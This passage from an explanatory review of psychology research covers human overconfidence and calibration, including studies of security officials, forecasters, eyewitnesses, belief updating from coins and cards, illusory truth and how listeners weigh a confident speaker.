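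Anyone who wants to help people judge better needs to know why their confidence doesn't match their accuracy, because someone who makes careless errors needs different help from someone who is always too sure. The cause matters less to a listener. If a speaker is right only 73% of the time when they say they are almost certain, the listener should give such a claim about a 73% chance of being true, whether the errors come from bias, carelessness or hard questions.

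### Two thousand security officials

Most of these studies tested students or paid volunteers, and people whose work depends on good judgement might do better. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Together they made 63,130 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

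When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of them used set phrases instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The officials were clearly worse calibrated on the 80% and 95% judgements than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. They were about as overconfident as a group of 775 people whom Friedman and colleagues had recruited online for an earlier study.

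Friedman scored accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). This is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought likelier were more often true, so they did know something, but their probabilities were too extreme, which cancelled the benefit. Someone who says 90% and is right 58% of the time scores about 0.35 on those statements, but would score about 0.24 by saying 58%.

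The officials were also more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. Friedman tested this by giving two randomly chosen groups opposite versions of the same question. One group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average estimates should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked about.

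Neither earlier objection can explain this result. A misleading question might convince people that Boko Haram had killed more, but then they should give the opposite version a correspondingly low probability. Random slips at the ends of the scale would push both averages towards 50%, and their sum towards 100%. The result suggests that merely asking whether a claim is true makes people somewhat readier to believe it, though the test does not measure overconfidence as a whole.

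In a further experiment, 689 officials first read a short text, which took two minutes on average. It told them that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed them a graph of the gap, and said that nearly all of those people would have scored better by being less certain. Officials who read the text averaged 0.274, better than the 0.291 averaged by the 643 who had not. The improvement is a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical official who read the text did better than about 60% of those who had not. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution.

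That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The study also can't show whether the effect lasted, since everyone took the survey only once. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had tried a one-sentence warning on half of their students and found no effect. They had far fewer people, so they could easily have missed a small improvement, and they didn't show the students how large the error usually was.

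The 58% figure doesn't measure how often security officials are right at work, because Friedman didn't draw his questions at random from everything they have to judge. The officials were also answering a quick survey, and would presumably take more care over a real decision.

### Groups that do better, or err the other way

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. American forecasters have been giving the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained on about 30% of the occasions when forecasters said 30%, and that forecasts were similarly accurate along most of the scale. The forecasters' ranges for the day's temperature were also well calibrated, so people can give ranges without making them too narrow.

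In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, Gideon Keren (1987) compared players' predictions with their results. In bridge, a pair undertakes to win a certain number of tricks, and everyone at the table soon learns whether they did. Before play began, Keren asked players to estimate the chance that the pair would succeed. Experts' estimates closely matched the results, while amateurs were overconfident.

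Feedback probably explains much of this success. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and can eventually compare hundreds of such forecasts with the weather that followed. Security officials almost never get such feedback. Friedman notes that the idea was new to every class he tested, and that American intelligence agencies have resisted keeping systematic scores of their analysts' accuracy. Without a score, people can take credit for the judgements that came out well and make excuses for the others.

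Forecasters have another advantage over people who answer quiz questions, though. Nobody picks the days they must forecast or the hands that bridge players are dealt, so both groups practise on something close to a random sample, and researchers test them on the same kind of sample. Comparing forecasters with students who answer trivia therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of fair questions. Keren's comparison of expert and amateur bridge players is better evidence that experience helps, because both groups estimated their chances in the same game, although experts also know more about bridge.

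Experience may do little to improve people's calibration if their judgments are never scored. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found little evidence that older people are more or less likely than younger people to overestimate their performance or how well they compare with others. But on some measures, older people were surer that they knew the truth. Prims and Moore suggest that a lifetime of experience may make people more confident without making them better calibrated.

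Some professionals are underconfident. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East. Events the analysts considered likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Friedman, whose own sample included officials at a Canadian staff college, suggests that officials may be instinctively overconfident but that their organisations make them more cautious, sometimes too cautious. Analysts write for readers who will remember a confident mistake, and they have time to check their work. Many of the forecasts may also have been easy for specialists, in which case the hard-easy effect would predict underconfidence too.

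Eyewitnesses to crimes are more reliable than their reputation suggests, at least when the police question them promptly and properly. John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reviewed experiments in which people watched a staged or filmed crime and then tried to pick the culprit out of a line-up. When the line-up was run properly, witnesses who were highly confident at their first identification were usually right, often more than 95% of the time, while those who were unsure were much less accurate. A properly run line-up contained only one suspect, who did not stand out, and the officer running it did not know who the suspect was. The officer also warned the witness that the culprit might not be there, and recorded the witness's confidence immediately after the identification.

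The figure of 95% comes from experiments in which the culprit was typically present in about half the line-ups. If the culprit is present less often in police line-ups, a confident witness will be wrong more often. Wixted and Wells also limit their conclusion to the first test. By the time of a trial, a witness may have seen the suspect's face several times and learned that the police made an arrest, and can sincerely feel certain about someone they once hesitated over. An officer who says "Good, you identified the suspect" can have the same effect. Unlike the feedback a forecaster gets from the weather, this comment tells the witness only what the officer already believed, so it raises confidence without providing any information about who committed the crime.

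### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

If some people are always too sure, listeners could learn to discount what they say. Researchers disagree about how far that is possible.

In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) asked 381 baseball fans to predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess ten people's weights from photographs. People who overestimated their scores on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another. The average correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For overplacement, which is overrating one's performance relative to other people's, it was 0.10. When 138 of the fans repeated the tasks ten months later, the correlations between their old and new results ranged from 0.17 to 0.46.

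Overprecision looked far more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. The researchers measured it by having people use sliders to show how they thought everyone's scores would be spread out, then comparing that spread with the true one, which was the same for everybody. The high correlation therefore shows only that people who drew a narrow spread for one task also drew a narrow spread for the others, perhaps out of habit in using the sliders. Li and colleagues measured overprecision in several ways and found that the results agreed poorly. They concluded that overconfidence depends more on the situation than on the person.

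Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report strong evidence of a "core overconfidence" that underlies all three kinds, lasts over time, and correlates with traits such as narcissism. They grant that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but say the trait is clear when measured with the methods psychologists use to study differences between people.

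The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Psychologists use a standard formula to calculate how reliable an average becomes as they add more measures. If any two tasks correlate at only 0.15, a person's average over ten tasks should correlate at about 0.64 with their average over ten others. Similarly, a whole exam measures a student's knowledge much better than a single question does. So a weak but real tendency could affect everything a person does and still be very hard to detect in any one task.

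Subtracting people's actual scores from their estimates gives a result that reflects ability as well as confidence. If two people both guess that they got six right, but one got four and the other eight, the first looks overconfident and the second underconfident. To avoid this problem, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, used a test on which skill hardly matters. People see a badly blurred picture for a quarter of a second and guess which of two things it shows, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. Li and her colleagues included this test when they repeated their study. On average, their participants thought they had got 2.4 out of 10 right but actually got 5.6, when tossing a coin would have given them about 5. So most people can appear underconfident on a test meant to identify overconfident people. The result also goes against the usual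 pattern, in which people overestimate themselves on hard tasks.

Genes seem to play a small part in overconfidence. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, a study of 1,120 twins, Tymula (2025) attributed about 19% of the differences in overestimation and 17% of those in overplacement to genetic differences. Most of the rest came from influences that twins did not share, which in twin studies normally include measurement error.

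A listener who knows that someone is overconfident about baseball therefore has little reason to distrust that person's views on medicine. A long record across many subjects would be more informative, but listeners seldom have one.

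## Experiments on how people turn evidence into confidence

Calibration tests can show that people are too sure, but they rarely show why, because the researcher doesn't know what evidence each person had in mind. Someone who says that absinthe is a liqueur may be remembering a label or a novel, or may be guessing. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by supplying the evidence themselves.

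### Three heads in three spins

Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), argued that people respond readily to how extreme evidence is but too little to its weight. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) includes an early version of the paper, in which 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin. Spinning, unlike tossing, tends to favour one side. The students knew that this coin landed on its favoured side three times in five, but not whether that side was heads or tails. They saw 12 samples of spins, all with more heads than tails, and for each gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

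Before any spins, the odds are even. A coin that favours heads lands heads with probability 0.6, and one that favours tails does so with probability 0.4. Each head therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the odds that the coin favours heads are

1.5^(*h* − *t*) to 1.

Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5 cubed, about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. Ten heads and seven tails give the same odds, because the seven tails cancel seven of the heads. But the median answer was 85% for the three spins and 59.5% for the seventeen.

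| Heads | Tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students were too confident when the sample was small and lopsided, and not confident enough when it was large and only slightly uneven. In principle, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the product of the sample's weight (the number of spins) and its extremeness (the surplus of heads as a share of all spins), so doubling either should double it. In the line that Tversky and Griffin fitted to the median answers, doubling the extremeness did double it, but doubling the number of spins raised it by only about 12%.

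In the ten samples in the table that contained any tails, the median answer was always within four points of the share of heads. Many students may have just reported that share, which is a sensible estimate of how often the coin lands heads but doesn't answer the question they were asked. Whether or not they did, they neglected weight, but the experiment doesn't show whether they thought the number of spins was unimportant or didn't know how to use it.

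People's neglect of the weight of evidence, such as the size of a sample, can explain two older findings that seemed to conflict. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people draw overly cautious conclusions from evidence. They had mostly shown people large samples with only moderately extreme results, and people who neglect sample size are too cautious about such evidence. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that people, including trained researchers, draw bold conclusions from small samples. They had asked about fairly large effects, which make people too bold when they overlook how small the sample is.

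Tversky and Griffin also used the idea to explain why people are sometimes underconfident when predicting their own behaviour. They asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues gave their preferred job a 66% chance, and 23 of them took it. In a larger test, 60 students predicted which of two political or social opinions they would endorse in a later poll. They were 81% confident on average and 87% accurate. Another 111 students, who forecast public events such as football results, were 77% confident and only 62% accurate. According to Tversky and Griffin, people have plenty of evidence about themselves but don't give it enough credit. The hard-easy effect would predict the same results, though, because the students found their own opinions much easier to forecast than public events.

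Whether people neglect weight may also depend on what they use the evidence for. In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac (2014) varied extremeness and weight separately in two simple visual tasks. Judging by how quickly people chose, they treated extremeness and weight about equally when making a choice. They overemphasised extremeness only when stating their confidence. If this holds more widely, a person can choose well and still mislead others about how confident to be.

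### Weak news and strong news

Even someone who sees only one piece of evidence can misjudge how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) observe that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, an employee praised by the boss may not know how much more likely a promotion has become. Someone with no idea would treat all praise as moderately informative, and so make too much of a passing compliment and too little of a glowing annual review. Someone with a rough idea, who knows it is rough, will still adjust their estimate of the praise's strength towards the middle. The economists therefore predicted that people would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

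One experiment used two decks of cards. For example, a green deck might contain 202 spades and 135 diamonds, and a purple deck the reverse. A computer picked a deck at random and showed the participant one card from it, and the participant gave the probability that the card had come from each deck. With these two decks, a spade makes the green deck 60% likely. Across its 500 participants, the experiment tested 16 strengths of evidence, from decks that were almost identical to decks in which a spade made one colour 95% likely.

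Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a probability of about 64%. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so the overreaction didn't come from participants feeling obliged to change their answer after every card.

Many earlier researchers had concluded that people generally underreact to evidence. A 2019 survey by Daniel Benjamin covered 500 experimental conditions in 21 papers, but none of the experiments that showed people a single such clue had used one weaker than 60%. Researchers had drawn a general conclusion from the range of problems they happened to set, as with the quiz questions that Gigerenzer criticised.

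Augenblick and colleagues measure strength as the logarithm of the odds that a card justifies. If *S* is the true strength, the average participant responded as if it were

0.88 × *S*^0.76.

This formula gives about 51.1% for a card that justifies 50.5%, and about 88% for one that justifies 95%. So the overreaction to weak evidence is large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Under this formula, a single weak card never raises confidence more than about 1.5 percentage points above what it justifies. The overreaction could matter more when people receive weak news day after day. Suppose someone reads 20 separate items that all point the same way, each of which justifies moving from 50% to 50.5%. Together they justify about 60%, but a reader who overreacted to each one as the card players did would reach about 71%.

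It is less certain that people add up news in this way. When the same researchers showed participants several cards at once, the participants reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength. This repeats Griffin and Tversky's finding with many more people. The reduction was about the same at every level of strength, so misjudging how strong a clue is seems to be separate from ignoring how many clues there are. In a large bundle of weak clues, the two mistakes would partly cancel out.

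The pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic, who had less practice at the task, or who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning. That fits the explanation, because people with a rougher estimate of the evidence's strength should shrink that estimate further. When participants could pay to see cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

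Rewards for accuracy can complicate results like these. *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one follow-up to Griffin and Tversky's paper, a 2015 study with a mixed outcome. In that study, allowing for people's dislike of risk significantly changed the estimates of how far they depart from the correct answer. Under some reward schemes, a person who dislikes risk does better to report a less extreme number than they believe. Augenblick and colleagues reduced this problem by having participants' answers determine their chance of winning a fixed bonus.

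### Basketball fans, bettors and investors

Questions about decks of 337 cards resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also ran a more natural test, in which 500 American basketball fans followed an imaginary game. With 2 minutes 40 seconds left in each quarter, the fans learned the score and each team's chance of winning, taken from a calculator based on past games. They then heard what happened on each of four possessions, such as a basket or a missed shot, and revised the chances after each one.

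A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of a game's result, and one in the last quarter is much stronger evidence. The fans knew this, but they didn't adjust enough. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter. They were even less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players, so familiarity with the subject did not correct the error.

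People might judge better when money is at stake, so the researchers also studied about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair and 22 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The price of a bet implies a probability, but nobody knows what the right probability was at each moment. They therefore used a rule about how much a sensible person's probabilities should move.

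The rule compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. *Movement* is the square of each change in probability, added up over time. *Uncertainty* is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is highest at 50% and zero once the result is known. When a bettor goes from 50% to 60%, movement is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The two amounts can differ in other cases, but they must be equal on average over many bets if people respond correctly to news. For example, a bettor who goes up three points and back down has moved with no overall fall in uncertainty. If movement is greater on average than the fall in uncertainty, that suggests overreaction, and if it is smaller, that suggests underreaction.

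In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news is weak, and too little towards the end. Options prices showed the same pattern, switching from too much movement to too little about ten trading days before the options expired. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to people playing for small prizes, but weaker evidence about its cause. Prices combine many people's beliefs with their attitudes to risk, and the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of news. Other mistakes, such as forgetting what one knew before the latest news arrived, can also make prices move too much.

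### When people neglect several things at once

Shrinking towards a middling strength can't explain the coin experiment by itself. Card players began to underreact when the evidence justified more than 64% confidence. Three heads in three spins justify 77% and five in five justify 88%, so if only total strength mattered, students should have given lower figures than these. They gave higher ones, 85% and 92.5%. Neglect of weight can't by itself explain why card players underreacted whenever the decks were very different, because everyone saw only one card, the smallest possible sample.

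In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) offer a way to combine the two. In their model, the strength of a piece of evidence depends on several features, such as how different the decks are and how many cards someone has drawn. People start with an estimate, based on experience, of how strong such evidence usually is, and adjust it for each feature only as far as they pay attention to that feature. Neglecting one feature makes them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card experiments. But when they neglect several, ignoring one can make them too sensitive to another, and they may then overreact to both weak and strong evidence.

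The coins seem to provide an example, since a student who ignores the number of spins may treat every sample as if it were of ordinary size, say nine spins. Three heads in three would then seem as strong as nine in nine. In samples of three spins, the median answers were too high for both the weak evidence (63% instead of 60%) and the stronger evidence (85% instead of 77%). However, a model with more features is easier to fit to any result, so it has to be tested on predictions made in advance. Bastianello and Imas report a series of experiments that support their predictions. In slides on the same model, Bastianello (2025) adds that people mostly underreact when they infer what produced the evidence and overreact when they forecast what will come next, because the two tasks bring different features to mind.

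Kwon and Shleifer (2025) argue instead that people notice the features of a problem that stand out and use only the statistics that go with them. As evidence, they report that answers to standard statistical puzzles bunch around several values and shift when irrelevant details of the wording change. On this view, a median of 60% could come from one group that reports the share of heads and another that does something else, rather than from a typical person who shrinks their estimate. Augenblick and colleagues found a smooth spread of answers in their experiments and suspect that bunching occurs when a problem contains only a few obvious numbers. The two accounts may each be right about different problems, but they imply different remedies, because telling people to be less sure might help someone who shrinks by the wrong amount but won't help someone who is answering the wrong question.

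How much weight people give to *base rates*, meaning how likely a claim was before the latest evidence, depends on how the researcher presents them. Tversky and Griffin told another 40 students how common each kind of coin was. When 90% of such coins favoured heads and ten spins gave five heads and five tails, the right answer was still 90%, because an even split favoured neither kind of coin. The median answer was 60%. When only 10% favoured heads and seven of ten spins came up heads, the right answer was 36%, and the median was 60% again. But in a second card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed the base rate by adding extra decks to choose from, and people gave it almost its full weight. So a person can be badly overconfident about a rare event in one version of a puzzle and nearly correct in another.

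### Looking for reasons on one side

To answer most everyday questions, people have to search their memories for evidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people mainly collect reasons for the answer they already prefer. They gave volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer answered ten questions in the usual way. For another ten, each volunteer first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. Overconfidence was markedly lower on these ten, and most of what remained was in answers that people called at least 90% certain.

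A second experiment, with 200 people, tested whether this came just from thinking harder. After choosing an answer, people wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing a reason against it improved their calibration, though by less than the full list had. It was also surprisingly difficult to do. Of the 66 people asked for reasons against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons for it, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Researchers later built on this experiment in trials of "consider the opposite" as a remedy for overconfidence.

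In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the reasons supporting the answer they chose. It correlated at 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for that answer, and at 0.39 with that of the first reason against the rejected one. The correlations were 0.00 for reasons that favoured the rejected answer and −0.02 for reasons against the chosen one. People had written down and rated these opposing reasons, but took almost no account of them when judging how sure they were of each answer.

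Ignoring the other side does not seem to be the whole problem. People who wrote one reason on each side improved only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and another 44 people who did so before choosing an answer did not improve at all. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the first group's opposing reasons often merely qualified the supporting ones. Perhaps a single supporting reason is enough to make people take a side.

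McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, showed that people could become overconfident even if they weighed the reasons for and against their own answer perfectly fairly, because they could still neglect how plausible the other answer is. Suppose someone is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and finds "liqueur" 70% plausible by itself. If "precious stone" would also seem 70% plausible by itself, their confidence in "liqueur" should be 50%. If it would seem only 30% plausible, their confidence should be 70%. Someone who considers only "liqueur" can't tell which case they are in, and on average the answer they ignore is more plausible than their confidence implies.

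McKenzie simulated this for 9,801 combinations of plausibility. Someone who took full account of the alternative was perfectly calibrated, and someone who ignored it was overconfident by 11.8 percentage points. McKenzie then reanalysed an experiment in which people had learned to diagnose imaginary diseases. Those who tended to neglect the alternative disease were overconfident by 17.5 points, but those who took it into account were still overconfident by 12.5. Neglecting the alternative therefore increased overconfidence but was not its main cause.

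Tversky and Griffin observed the same neglect when they asked 50 students about foreign coins. Each coin was equally likely to be one of two types. One type came up heads 60% of the time, and the other came up heads 50% of the time for some coins and 25% for others. The students estimated the probability that a coin was the 60% type after it came up heads in seven of 12 spins. When the other type was 50%, this result was barely evidence for either type. The right answer was 54%, and the median answer was 55%. When the other type was 25%, the same result was very strong evidence for the 60% type. The right answer was 95%, but the median answer was only 65%. The students had mostly judged how well seven heads fitted the 60% type, and paid little attention to how badly they fitted the other.

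McKenzie and Koriat disagree about which reasons people ignore. McKenzie proposes that people consider only their own answer, in which case they should notice its weaknesses and overlook those of its rival. Koriat's volunteers instead became more confident when they had reasons against the rejected answer, and reasons against the chosen one made no difference. This favours Koriat's account for quiz questions, although the volunteers had just filled in boxes for both answers and so were unlikely to forget the one they rejected.

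### Hearing a claim again

Repetition alone can also make people surer of a claim. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, on a seven-point scale. The students attended three sessions, two weeks apart. Each session had 60 statements, 20 of which appeared in all three. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

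The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The habit is understandable, because most of what people hear repeatedly is true, and ten people reaching a conclusion separately is better evidence than one person reaching it. But the students had heard the statements again from the same experimenters, so the repetition gave them no new evidence.

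*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh, 2015) reports that people rated false statements as truer if they had seen them before, even when a later test showed that they knew the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge protects people from this effect. One of the statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants could have checked such a statement against what they knew, but sometimes relied on its familiarity instead.

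Repetition has less effect on belief in absurd claims. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that seeing an invented headline once before made it seem more accurate, but found no such effect for statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, repeated equally implausible statements five times and used a finer rating scale. Truth ratings rose slightly, but people still judged the statements false on average, and about half of them rated repeated statements no truer, or even less true, than new ones. Repetition probably increases belief most when people find a claim plausible and have no strong opinion about it. A small rise in ratings also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone would act on the claim.

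People can underrate quantity when they see it as a sample size and overrate it when repetition makes a claim feel familiar. A student who sees a coin land heads in 19 of 33 spins has good evidence but gives it too little weight, while someone who hears the same claim five times from one source may give the repeats more weight than they deserve.

### Not noticing what is missing

People who have seen only half the evidence may feel as well informed as people who have seen all of it. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Some read the arguments on both sides, and the rest read only about half the material, mostly arguments for one side. Both groups thought they had about the same share of the information they needed, and felt equally competent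 to decide. Among those who read half the material, recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read, and they expected most other people to agree with them.

These participants had no particular reason to suspect anything was missing. People who read a short article normally assume its author has included the main points, and would never decide anything otherwise. The decision was also imaginary, so getting it wrong had no consequences. The study shows that a one-sided account doesn't feel one-sided to a reader new to the subject.

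People do respond to thin evidence when they can see that it is thin. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that Tversky describes, people preferred to bet on a box with 50 red and 50 green balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture, although they had no reason to think either colour more likely in the second box. The two boxes resemble the urns that Keynes used to distinguish probability from the weight of evidence. Tversky and Chip Heath proposed that such bets depend on how knowledgeable people feel, and that people feel less knowledgeable when missing information is pointed out, especially if someone else has it.

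Feeling knowledgeable is a poor guide to being right. Heath and Tversky recruited people who considered themselves expert in football but not politics, or the reverse, and had them predict 40 games and election results. The participants then ranked bets on their own predictions against lotteries with the same chance of winning as they had given those predictions. They liked bets in their own field best, the lotteries next and bets in the other field least. But the lotteries would have won about 70% of the time, predictions in the other field 65%, and predictions in their own field only 60%. Participants gave up about 15% of their expected winnings by choosing bets in their own field over the lotteries.

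### From coins to ordinary beliefs

The coin puzzle has a right answer only if students accept that the spins were independent, that the coin's bias was exactly three in five, and that the experimenter reported the results honestly. Outside the laboratory, a report of 19 heads in 33 spins might be mistaken or invented, so a sensible listener would give it less weight. Some underreaction to strong evidence could therefore come from a habit that is useful in ordinary life but not needed in the experiment. The habit would have to be extreme to explain the students' answers, though. For 60% confidence to be reasonable when the spins justify 88%, a student would need to think there was about a three in four chance that the sample was worthless.

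The basketball and market studies are the best evidence that insensitivity to strength occurs outside puzzles, because the same pattern appeared among people who knew the subject or had money at stake. There is less evidence of this kind for neglect of weight. In the coin experiments, students could read the size of each sample and still took too little account of it. In ordinary life, people often have to work out how much evidence they have. A diner who hears three friends praise a restaurant doesn't know whether they ate there separately or all read the same review. This uncertainty might make neglect of weight worse, but people may be better at judging how much their friends know than at interpreting a number of spins.

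Researchers have mostly studied these mistakes one at a time, while a real belief can involve several of them. Someone might read a striking story about one patient, recall two similar cases but none that went the other way, see the story again the next day, and never learn that a large trial found no effect. Each of these could raise the person's confidence, but the experiments don't show how the effects combine. Adding up the effect sizes would only give a guess, because the studies used different scales and a person who is already nearly certain has little room to become surer.

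## Experiments on how listeners judge a confident speaker

A patient who can't make sense of a drug trial judges what the doctor says about it partly by how sure the doctor sounds. Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and works often enough to be worth using. How often this one misleads people depends on which speakers they meet and what else they learn about those speakers.

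### Why it can be sensible to follow the surer person

Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants. One has heard about both from her sister and has a 90% chance of picking the better one. The other is close to guessing and has a 60% chance. If they toss a coin to decide whose choice to follow, they will eat at the better restaurant 75% of the time. If they instead follow whoever sounds surer, and that is the friend who knows more, they will choose the better one 90% of the time without either explaining her reasons.

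The friends don't have to be well calibrated for this to work. If the first says she is 99% sure and the second says 80%, both are exaggerating, but the surer friend is still the better guide. If the second friend then adopts the figure of 99%, she becomes overconfident by nine points, although she was right to defer. Listeners can choose well between speakers as long as those who know more sound surer than those who know less, but they can safely copy a speaker's level of confidence only if the speaker is well calibrated.

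Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the heuristic in 1995, showed mathematically that it leads two people to the best joint decision when they want the same result but have different information. They assumed that people generally sound surer when they know more. The argument doesn't cover a used-car dealer who promises that a car will run another five years, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts.

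In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people with better evidence are more confident, and whether their partners then follow them. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, which the other couldn't see. On most rounds, one partner's likeness closely resembled the suspect, and the other's resembled none of the nine faces. The partners could talk for two minutes before each wrote an answer. They earned 40p each if both chose the suspect, 20p each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

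When the partners had unequal evidence, both chose the suspect in 61% of rounds, both chose the same wrong face in 32%, and they disagreed in the rest. In a pilot study, volunteers who worked alone chose the suspect 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. If one person had the good likeness, another had the poor one, and they answered separately, both would choose the suspect only about 5% of the time, so talking helped the less informed partner a lot.

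Many of these pairs spent their two minutes comparing ears and hairstyles, so reasons may have persuaded them more than confidence did. For the second experiment, the researchers chose a task that gives people little to discuss. They asked 82 students which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner saw a third shape that clearly matched one of the two, and the other saw one midway between them. Both partners chose the right shape 86% of the time. Judging by another pilot study, two people answering separately would both have chosen it about 48% of the time.

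In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others sent instant messages from separate rooms. Both groups did about equally well, so the students didn't need facial expressions or tone of voice to work out who knew more. They could still use timing as a cue, since the better-informed partner was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of rounds. Students who often suggested an answer first tended to get their way more often, even on rounds when their evidence was weak. On those rounds, students with dominant personalities were more persuasive too. A forceful person who answers quickly may therefore win over a partner who knows more.

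These experiments show that people with shared interests can pool what they know quickly, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence. The better-informed partner often had better reasons to give as well. The payments also rewarded agreement, even on a wrong answer, so a student who didn't know the answer could sensibly agree without being convinced. In the second experiment, participants with weak evidence followed their partners without becoming any surer. They finished about 68% confident, slightly less than the pilot volunteers who had judged such shapes alone.

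### Wrong for good reasons, or right by luck

To test whether listeners treat confidence as evidence in itself, researchers have to show them speakers whose confidence doesn't match the evidence. Several researchers have done this with imaginary witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that witnesses lost more credibility for a mistake if they had been confident about it. After a mistake, a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one.

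In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explained this as a presumption that speakers are calibrated. Listeners who know nothing else about a speaker assume that the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. When they learn that the speaker was confident about something false, they drop the assumption and trust the speaker's other claims less. This is roughly what a careful listener should do, because a mistake counts more heavily against someone who claimed to be almost certain.

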